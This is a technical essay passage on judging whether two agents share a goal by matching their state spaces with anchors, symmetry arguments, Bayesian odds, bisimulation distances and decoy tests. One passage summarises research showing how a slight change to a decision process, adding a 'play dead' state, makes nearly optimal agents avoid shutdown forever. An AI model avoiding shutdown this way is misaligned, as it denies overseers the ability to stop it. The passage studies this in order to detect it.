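In general, an anchor helps only if the remaining maps send the anchored state to different states. The same number of maps then send it to each of those states, so the anchor eliminates at least half of the maps. An analyst who uses only anchors that help needs at most $\log_2 N$ of them to reduce $N$ maps to one.

Comparing two particular goals can take fewer anchors. The engineer's two anchors in the house differ only in the light, so every remaining map must match light with light. That still leaves 9! = 362,880 ways to match the other nine variables, but all of them map "the door is open" to a variable other than the light, so its correlation with "the light is on" is always zero.

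### One anchor can decide the verdict

For rewards A and B, matching position 0 of A's ring with position 0 of B's gives a correlation of 0.864 and an EPIC distance of 0.26 under both remaining maps. Matching position 0 of A's ring with position 2 of B's gives a correlation of −0.227 and a distance of 0.78 under one remaining map, and −0.364 and 0.83 under the other. Only the anchor differs between the two cases, since the rewards and dynamics are the same.

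A and B differ under all 12 maps, so here the anchor changes only how far apart they are. In other cases, it can determine whether two goals are identical or opposite. Suppose positions 0, 1 and 2 are the safe states on both rings, and one agent wants to be in a safe state and the other in an unsafe one. If position 1 matches position 1, both remaining maps give a correlation of −1. If position 1 matches position 4, both give a correlation of 1. We can't determine from the dynamics which anchor is right, so whoever supplies it must have good evidence for it.

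### Tasks as anchors

Sometimes people know that two agents were carrying out the same task but not which of their states match. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of knowledge to train a learner to imitate an expert with a different body, viewpoint or dynamics. The learner gets demonstrations of several tasks from both sides. Each pair of demonstrations shares a task, such as walking, but nobody has matched the individual states, and the two sides may work at different speeds.

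The paper's maps are called *MDP reductions*. A reduction from model $x$ to model $y$ consists of a function on states and a function on actions that meet three conditions:

1. If a state and action in $x$ map to a pair that some optimal policy uses in $y$, then some optimal policy uses the original pair in $x$.
2. Every state and action used by an optimal policy in $y$ has something in $x$ that maps to it.
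3. For those optimal pairs, the two functions preserve the dynamics. (The theory assumes that actions have certain outcomes.)

A learner with a reduction can translate its state into the expert's model, look up the expert's action and translate that action back. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting policy is optimal for the learner.

One task may allow many reductions. Kim and colleagues call two pairs of models *joint alignable* if at least one reduction works for both pairs. The learner looks for a map that works for all its training tasks. For example, suppose two agents on identical rings both have the task "go to the dock", at position 0. Of the 12 maps, only the identity and one reflection work for this task. For a second shared task, "go to the window", at position 2, only the identity and a different reflection work. The identity is therefore the only map that works for both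 tasks.

A reduction depends on which behaviour is optimal, so it also depends on the rewards. The definition is too permissive when applied directly to A and B. For patient agents that may start anywhere on the ring, every move that is optimal under A is also optimal under B, so the identity is a reduction from B's model to A's even though the two rewards differ. An analyst can avoid the circularity by finding the map from other tasks that both agents are known to share, and then using that map to compare A and B.

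Kim and colleagues tested their maps on new tasks in a similar way. They first compared the maps with the correct answer in three simulated problems where they knew it, which is better evidence for a map than good performance alone. The average error was 0.057 for two pendulums, 0.178 for a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and 0.092 for a robot arm seen from another viewpoint. The best competing methods had errors of 0.72, 1.62 and 5.12.

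They then used the maps in six transfer problems, such as having a two-jointed arm learn from a three-jointed one. The learner practised reaching for some targets, then had to reach for 12 others placed as far from them as possible. In other problems, it pushed a block or traced letters. The translated demonstrations were about as useful as demonstrations from the learner's own body. Kim and colleagues leave open how to choose the smallest sufficient set of training tasks.

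### How far can structure go without anchors?

If real models have few symmetries, matching them may require few anchors or none. The closest large-scale evidence comes from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent texts or images. Networks usually give similar things similar embeddings, but the numbers from two networks aren't directly comparable. According to a conjecture called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks arrange things more similarly as they improve. If so, it might be possible to match their embeddings by comparing distances within each network, as Gromov-Wasserstein methods do for states.

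For text this can work very well. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator called vec2vec on one network's embeddings of a million texts and another network's embeddings of a million different texts. The training rewards translations that resemble real embeddings, return to the original when translated back, and preserve the similarities between texts. Between five text networks, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one, out of 8,192, in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of the 20 translations were easy because the embeddings already matched almost perfectly. In the other 14, the untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

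The method was less accurate on other kinds of networks and data. With CLIP, a network trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. On medical records, it fell to about 1% for one pair of text networks. Training was also unreliable. Of 15 runs from different random starts, 14 reached 80% accuracy for two related networks, but only 3 did for two unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but an analyst without any known pairs couldn't calculate each run's accuracy to choose the best.

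Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced this training with a simpler procedure. It groups each network's embeddings into clusters, matches clusters across the networks by their similarities to the other clusters in their own network, then fits and refines a linear map. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* compared the two methods on ten pairs of text networks, reporting averages instead of best runs. With vec2vec, 41% of the candidates lay closer to the translation than the correct match did, compared with 0.03% for Dar's method and 50% for guessing. Dar calls the matched clusters anchors, but they come from the internal structure, so they wouldn't be independent in the sense used here. If the clusters had a symmetry, the procedure could match them with their mirror image.

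Matching images with text is harder. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged the embeddings for each of ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, and matched the image classes with the text classes using only the distances within each set. With the best image network, they matched 80% of the classes correctly on one image dataset and 100% on another, compared with 10% for guessing.

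A map can fit the structure approximately and still be mostly wrong. In one comparison, random matches had an average mismatch of 1.81, and the best possible match, which got every class right, had 0.32. A standard method reached 0.55 but matched only 38% of the classes correctly.

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select classes that images and text represented similarly. Accuracy still fell as the number of classes grew. Their results show that such classes exist, but not that someone could find them without the pairing. The researchers also list two other obstacles: symmetry, and abstract ideas such as freedom of speech, which may have no counterpart in pictures.

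*Shared Geometry* later matched individual images and captions without known pairs or selected classes. On average, 15.4% of the candidates lay closer than the correct match, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. The matches were usually right about the general kind of scene but wrong about the details. Adding just 20 known pairs helped a great deal, and the method then equalled or beat five of seven competing methods that had 1,000.

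Researchers disagree about which kind of structure is common to images and text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the two agree well on broad categories but less well on the fine ordering within a class. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which corrects for network size, finds little sign of growing agreement in the overall arrangement but strong agreement about which items are close neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that agreement between images and text remains well below agreement between two networks of the same kind. Until this is resolved, a match made without known pairs is a poor basis for comparing goals that depend on details, such as whether a diamond is real.

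*Shared Geometry* points to another reason to collect known pairs. The usual measures of whether two networks are similar enough to match require them, and nobody has a reliable substitute. So an analyst who finds a map from structure alone still needs some known pairs to check it.

### Wrong anchors

The dynamics can reveal some mistaken anchors. Suppose the correct map on the ring is the identity, and the analyst anchors position 0 correctly but matches position 1 with the wrong position. Three of the four possible wrong positions are too far from position 0, so no map that preserves the dynamics respects both anchors. The fourth, position 5, gives the mirror image, which also preserves the dynamics, so the mistake goes undetected. If the dynamics are uninformative, a mistake can be detected only when two anchors give the same state different partners.

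Extra anchors help if their errors are independent. When action names are trustworthy, each anchor on the ring determines one rotation, so with several anchors we can choose the rotation that most of them give. If each anchor is wrong 10% of the time, at least two out of three are right 97% of the time.

Errors with a common cause are more dangerous because the anchors can all be wrong and still be consistent with one another. Suppose an agent walks clockwise at one step per second while two models record its position, and the second recording starts two seconds late. Pairing the recordings entry by entry shifts every match by two positions. The anchors are still consistent with one another and with the dynamics, so adding more of them makes the analyst more confident without revealing the error. If both models had reward A, the shifted match would give a correlation of −0.364 even though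 the rewards are identical. Recording an agent that sometimes stops or turns would reveal the delay, because the pairs would then be inconsistent with one another.

Some methods also give each known pair a lot of influence. During refinement, *Shared Geometry* weights the known pairs so that together they count about as much as 10,000 guessed ones. With 20 known pairs, each counts as much as about 500 guessed ones, so one wrong pair could seriously distort the correspondence.

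### Anchors chosen with the rewards in view

An analyst can also choose the anchors freely. When the dynamics are uninformative, choosing five anchors in a six-state model fixes the whole bijection. On the ring, a neutral-sounding rule such as "match the two destinations" pairs the states worth 3, which is the most favourable match that the dynamics allow.

Selecting among anchors can mislead even when all of them are correct. If the identity is the correct map in the earlier example of agents that want safe and unsafe states, an anchor for position 1 shows that the goals are opposites. An anchor for position 0 leaves two maps, with correlations of −1 and 1/3. An analyst who uses only the second anchor and then picks the more favourable map can report mild agreement between opposite goals without stating a false match. To prevent this, the analyst should use all the available anchors and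 report the result for every remaining map.

### States that no anchor reaches

Dynamics can extend a few anchors to other states. On the ring, for example, two anchors determine all six positions. This works only for states that the dynamics connect to the anchors. If each model consists of two separate rings, anchors that determine the map on the first ring still leave 12 possible maps for the second.

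People also can't collect anchors for states they can't recognise. In the example of the diamond and the camera, the training cases are anchors. The direct translator and the human simulator both fit all of them, and their answers differ only in cases where nobody can supply another anchor.

Even correct and complete anchors may not determine the reward in a finer model. Suppose an agent thinks a line has ten positions, worth 0 to 9 from left to right, then learns that it has 100. Each old position covers ten new ones, and the agent knows exactly which. If every new position inherits the reward of its old position, the reward rises by 1 every ten positions. It could instead rise by 0.1 at each position, which may be closer to what the designer wanted. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.995 and an EPIC distance of only 0.05, but an agent starting at the left end would stop at the 91st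 position under the first and continue to the 100th under the second.

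## When does agreement count as evidence that two goals are the same?

Sometimes people know that two agents share a goal before comparing their rewards. Suppose a company builds two delivery robots to one specification, and each robot models its route as a six-state ring. The first robot has reward A, which is 3 at position 0 and 1 at position 1. The second robot's states are numbered independently, and its reward is 3 at position 4 and 1 at position 3. Of the 12 maps that preserve the dynamics, only the reflection that sends 0 to 4 and 1 to 3 makes the rewards agree. The engineers can accept this map because the specification guarantees that the rewards agree under the correct map.

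Imitation learning relies on the same kind of knowledge. Kim and colleagues' method gets it from shared training tasks, while Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning assumes that the rewards correspond.

Suppose an auditor who hasn't read the specification wants to know whether the robots share a goal. If the auditor uses the engineers' map, the rewards agree perfectly. But the engineers chose that map because it makes the rewards agree, and they would have found such a map for any second reward whose 3 and 1 are on neighbouring states, even if the second robot was heading for a different depot. The auditor should read the specification, because it is the only evidence that the robots share a goal.

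A related experiment shows how fitting a map to the task can spoil a comparison. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) joined the first part of one image classifier to the last part of another with a simple map between their activations. They trained the map either to produce correct classifications or only to reproduce the second network's usual activations, without using the correct labels.

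Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to itself. Maps fitted without the labels passed every time. Maps trained on the task passed 64% of the time for one type of network and 24% for the other. The task training started from maps fitted without the labels, so the training itself must have caused the failures. They found that it tends to produce activations unlike any the second network normally has. The second network still classifies these activations correctly, so a good score didn't mean that the two layers were alike.

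### Inferring the goal and the map together

An analyst who knows neither the map nor whether the goals are the same can infer both at once with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{same}, \varphi \mid A, B) \propto P(\text{same})\,P(\varphi)\,P(B \mid A, \varphi, \text{same})$$

$P(\text{same})$ is the probability the analyst gave to a shared goal before seeing the rewards. Suppose there are $M$ admissible maps, all equally likely, and that agents with the same goal have identical rewards under the right map. Suppose also that if the goals differ, B is equally likely to be any of the $N$ arrangements of its values. If $k$ of the maps make the rewards identical, the evidence multiplies the odds of a shared goal by

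$$\frac{P(B \mid A, \text{same})}{P(B \mid A, \text{different})} = \frac{k/M}{1/N} = \frac{kN}{M}$$

With a free choice among bijections, exactly $M/N$ of them make the rewards identical, so the factor is 1. The analyst ends with the same probability as at the start. This holds for any two finite rewards with the same list of values. (The fact that the lists contain the same values may be some evidence, but the analyst can learn that by sorting them, without any map.)

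On the ring, $N$ is 30, and the factor grows as the admissible set shrinks:

| Admissible maps | Number of maps | Arrangements of B's values that can match A exactly | Effect of an exact match on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bijections | 720 | 30 of 30 | × 1 |
| Maps that preserve the dynamics | 12 | 12 of 30 | × 2.5 |
| The same, with one anchor | 2 | 2 of 30 | × 15 |
| The same, with two anchors that fix the map | 1 | 1 of 30 | × 30 |

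With a factor of 2.5, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. An analyst who initially assigned a 50% probability to a shared goal ends at 71%, while one who started at 1% ends at about 2.5%. With two anchors, they end at 97% and 23%.

The prior also affects how confident the analysts should be in the map. If the goals are the same, the map that makes the rewards agree must be the right one. If the goals differ, the rewards give no information about the map, and this one has the same 1 in 12 chance of being right as any other. Without anchors, the first analyst should therefore give it a probability of about 74% and the second about 11%. Someone who assumed a shared goal from the start would give it 100%. If that person publishes the map and a colleague uses it to test whether the goals agree, the colleague will mistake the original assumption for a finding.

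The factor also depends on what the analyst expects of *different* goals. Suppose engineers usually put a small reward next to a large one to guide the agent towards it. Two unrelated goals would then each have their 3 and 1 on neighbouring states, leaving 12 likely arrangements instead of 30. An exact match under one of the 12 dynamics-preserving maps would no longer change the odds, and even with two anchors the factor would be 12.

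No admissible map makes rewards A and B match exactly, so the factor is zero. Allowing for errors in the rewards would raise the factor above zero, but the analyst would have to say how large such errors usually are.

### Distances that use rewards to match states

Some distances compare two whole decision processes without requiring the user to supply a map between their states. They come from the bisimulation metric in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004). Two states are close under this metric if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

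The original metric compares states within one process and matches actions by name. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, let any action match any other, which they called lax bisimulation. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to states in two different processes. Their distance $d$ is defined by

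$$d(s,s') = \max\Big\{\max_a \min_{a'} \delta,\ \max_{a'} \min_a \delta\Big\}$$

$$\delta = |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a')| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T_1(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_2(\cdot \mid s',a')\big)$$

The quantity $\delta$ compares an action in one state with an action in the other. Its second term, the Wasserstein distance $W_d$, is the average distance between next states under the coupling of the two transition distributions that minimizes this average. The first line pairs each action with its closest counterpart in the other state and takes the largest $\delta$ among these pairs. Because $d$ appears on both sides, one starts with every distance at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until the distances converge.

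*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* measures how far apart the two processes are with a Hausdorff distance, using a version of $d$ that matches actions by name. This distance pairs each state with its closest counterpart in the other process and takes the largest of the resulting distances. The pairs don't have to come from a single map, and several states may share a counterpart.

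Tao and colleagues proved that the best achievable returns from $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most $d(s,s')$. This bound shows that A and B are different decision problems on the ring. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent starting in the state worth 1 under A can earn a return of 4. The closest achievable return from any state under B is 3, so the Hausdorff distance is at least 1.

A distance of zero, however, does not show that two goals are the same. In the earlier example of rings with three safe and three unsafe states, one agent wants to be in safe states and the other in unsafe ones. Rotating by three positions matches both their rewards and their dynamics, so the distance is zero even when actions are matched by name.

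This isn't a fault in what the distance was designed for. Tao and colleagues match each state of a new process with the closest state of an old one, then use the old policy there. If the old policy was optimal, the return lost is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s'} \min_s d(s,s')$$

Rewards belong in this matching because the aim is to score well on the new process's reward, whatever that reward is. On the two rings, the transferred policy works perfectly, since it takes the second agent to the unsafe states that earn it reward. Tao and colleagues also used the distance to choose which simulations of a wireless network to train an agent in. The engineers already know what the network should achieve and want to find the simulation that most resembles the network.

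A large distance doesn't prove that two goals differ either, because the distance depends on differences of scale that EPIC removes. If the second ring's reward is reward A doubled, the goal is the same on both rings. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the best state has a long-run value of 6 on the first ring and 12 on the second, so the Hausdorff distance is at least 6.

Removing the reward term from $\delta$ to make the matching independent of the rewards leaves nothing in the equation to tell states apart. The distances start at zero and stay there, so every state matches every other. In a small example from Ferns and colleagues, all states become equivalent for the same reason once their rewards are equal, whatever the transition probabilities. Replacing the reward term with a difference in sensor readings would make the matching independent of reward, but would leave the usual problem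 of different states that look alike.

Two processes can also be a small distance apart and still differ in a way that matters to people. *Quantifying stability* considers agents whose best policies eventually enter a shutdown state they can't leave. The paper changes such a process by redirecting every transition into shutdown to a new state in which the agent can "play dead". One action in this state earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning the agent to normal operation. The new process can be as close to the old one as we like, yet every nearly optimal policy now avoids shutdown forever.

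The same paper proves that this can't happen if no other state is too close to the shutdown state. In that case, if nearly optimal policies in the original process reach shutdown within $N$ steps on average, those in any sufficiently similar process do so within $N+1$. An analyst who relies on a small distance therefore also needs to check whether any state that matters has near-copies.

### A test for agreement

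If nobody knows beforehand whether the goals are the same, the analyst can test for agreement as follows:

1. Fix the admissible set of maps before looking at either reward.
2. Calculate the agreement under every map in the set, and report the best, the worst and the average.
3. Repeat the whole search with decoys, such as shuffled and negated versions of one reward.
4. Check any map chosen for its good fit on rewards that played no part in the choice.

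*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) takes a precaution similar to the first step when comparing the activity of monkey neurons with the embeddings of AI models. The researchers sorted the neurons by similarity to make patterns visible. Sorting and comparing the same data could have created a pattern by itself, so they used separate data to determine the order.

For A and B over the 12 maps, the best correlation is 0.864, the worst is −0.364 and the average is exactly 0. The average would be 0 for any two rewards on these rings, because the 12 maps send each state to every position equally often and the carried rewards average out to a constant. An analyst who doesn't know which map is right therefore has no reason to expect agreement on average, however high the best correlation is. If an anchor matches position 0 with position 0, every remaining map gives a correlation of 0.864, so the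 agreement no longer depends on choosing a favourable map.

To judge B's best score of 0.864, we can rearrange B's values in all 30 ways and search the 12 maps again for each. In 12 arrangements the 3 and 1 are neighbours, and some map makes the reward identical to A. In the other 18, the best map matches the 3s but not the 1s and scores 0.864. Every arrangement scores at least as high as B, so B's score is no evidence of a shared goal.

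*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (the work of Gröger, Wen and Brbić) gives the general formula for such a test. Let $s_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed score and $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)}$ the scores of $K$ shuffled versions. The $p$-value, roughly the chance of scoring this well if the two things are unrelated, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

If we use the other 29 arrangements as the shuffles, B has $p = 1$, and a reward that can match A exactly has $p = 12/30 = 0.4$.

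Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains that if they judge that score against shuffled data from a single pair of layers, unrelated networks can look alike, and deeper networks look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers can avoid this error by searching for the best pair again after each shuffle.

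Suppose an analyst finds an exact match on the ring by searching all 12 maps, but scores each shuffled reward under just one of them. Only 1 arrangement in 30 matches exactly under that map, so $p$ appears to be 0.033, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Searching all 12 maps for each shuffled reward gives the correct value of 0.4, which is not significant.

How much a search can raise the best score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. If unrelated pairs have an average score of $\mu$ and a typical spread of $\sigma$, the expected best score is at most

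$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. For a reward with a different value in each square of the 10 × 10 grid, $\sigma$ is about 0.1. The square root is about 1.4 for the 8 maps that preserve the dynamics and about 19 for all the bijections. Even with $C = 1$, the second value would allow a correlation above 1, so the formula sets no useful limit on a free choice. Among the 8 maps, by contrast, a correlation of 0.5 would arise from random shuffling less than once in 100,000 searches. Real agreement between detailed goals can therefore pass the test easily.

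The shuffle must disrupt only the comparison. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same shuffle to every layer of a network, which breaks the link between the two networks but keeps each network's layers consistent with one another. For rewards, this means shuffling B's values without changing the second ring's dynamics.

### Which decoys?

Researchers who study language models faced a similar problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. A probe may learn the property by itself instead of finding it in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word gets a random label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control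 task.

When labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, two types of probe were almost equally accurate, but their selectivity was very different:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe's accuracy is little evidence about the network, since the probe could learn random labels nearly as well. In another task, involving grammatical links between words, the same type of probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0% against 92.3%). Rewards A and B give a similar result. The 30 arrangements' best correlations with A average 0.918, so B's selectivity, measured the same way, is −0.055.

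Hewitt and Liang found that controls could also reverse a ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of a network than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have made individual words easier to recognise and memorise. An analyst ranking pairs of goals by raw agreement could make the same mistake, because agreement is easier to produce for some pairs of models than for others.

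*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the method has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Decoy scores similarly depend on the symmetries of the models, so the analyst must calculate them separately for each pair.

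*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best possible method for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which isn't enough for the real task.

The same objection applies to shuffled rewards, which rarely look like goals anyone would choose. On the walled grid, suppose one agent's reward rises steadily from left to right and the other's from bottom to top. Two of the 8 maps make them agree perfectly. A random shuffle of the 100 values would almost never agree perfectly under any of the maps, so a test against shuffles would treat the match as overwhelming evidence that the goals are the same. But if the decoys are the four rewards that each rise steadily towards a different wall, all four also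 match perfectly, so the agreement is no longer evidence of a shared goal.

This also solves the problem in the house example, where one agent wanted the light on and the other wanted the door open. The natural decoys are the 20 goals that require a single variable to be on or off. If the admissible maps can swap variables, all 20 can match "the light is on". Once the engineer's two anchors identify the light, only one of the 20 can match, so an exact match has $p = 1/20$.

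*The Platonic Brain* (2026) builds more realistic decoys for recordings of brain activity, in which neighbouring moments tend to be alike. It slides one whole recording against the other and moves whatever falls off the end to the beginning, instead of shuffling individual moments. The shift keeps the order of events but breaks the true pairing in time. There are few enough possible shifts to try them all.

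The same decoys would fail on the ring without anchors. The 12 maps already include every rotation, so rotating B doesn't change its best score, and even a true match would tie with all its decoys. Decoys need to preserve the features that goals usually have without being relabellings of the reward under test.

Negating a reward is a quicker check, and it can reveal a different problem. In the example of safe and unsafe states, a goal and its negation both reach a correlation of 1, so perfect agreement doesn't distinguish them. B reaches a correlation of 0.864 with A, while its negation reaches only 0.364. An analyst who checked only the negation would conclude that B's agreement with A was meaningful, even though every shuffled version of B did at least as well.

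Including a reward that should agree also helps. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from the true reward of a simulated robot arm to several others, including a random reward and a potential-shaped copy of the true one. The estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance to the shaped copy was about 0.9, although the real distance is 0. Without that copy, an analyst might take a distance of 0.9 as proof that two goals differ.

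### Rewards that the fit never used

Testing a map on held-out states can expose a free bijection, but not the map that swaps the light and the door. Holding out whole rewards is a better check. If the agents are known to share a second task, the same map should also make their rewards for that task agree. On the ring, a shared task such as going to the dock works like an anchor. In the house, the second task must involve the light or the door, because the bad map would still pass if the shared task were closing the window.

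Agents' rewards often have several parts, so an analyst can choose a map using one part and test it on the others, even when nobody knows whether the agents share any task. Suppose each agent has a main reward and three destinations, one each for charging, loading and repairs, and the analyst chooses the map using only the main reward. If the two agents' destinations are unrelated and each could be anywhere on the ring, all three will match by chance only once in 216 times. Agreement on the destinations would be much stronger evidence than agreement on the main reward used to choose the map.

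But the parts must be able to vary independently. If all of the second agent's rewards are mirror images of the first's, a map chosen using one part will fit every other part. The analyst would then need an anchor to discover that the agents are heading in opposite directions.
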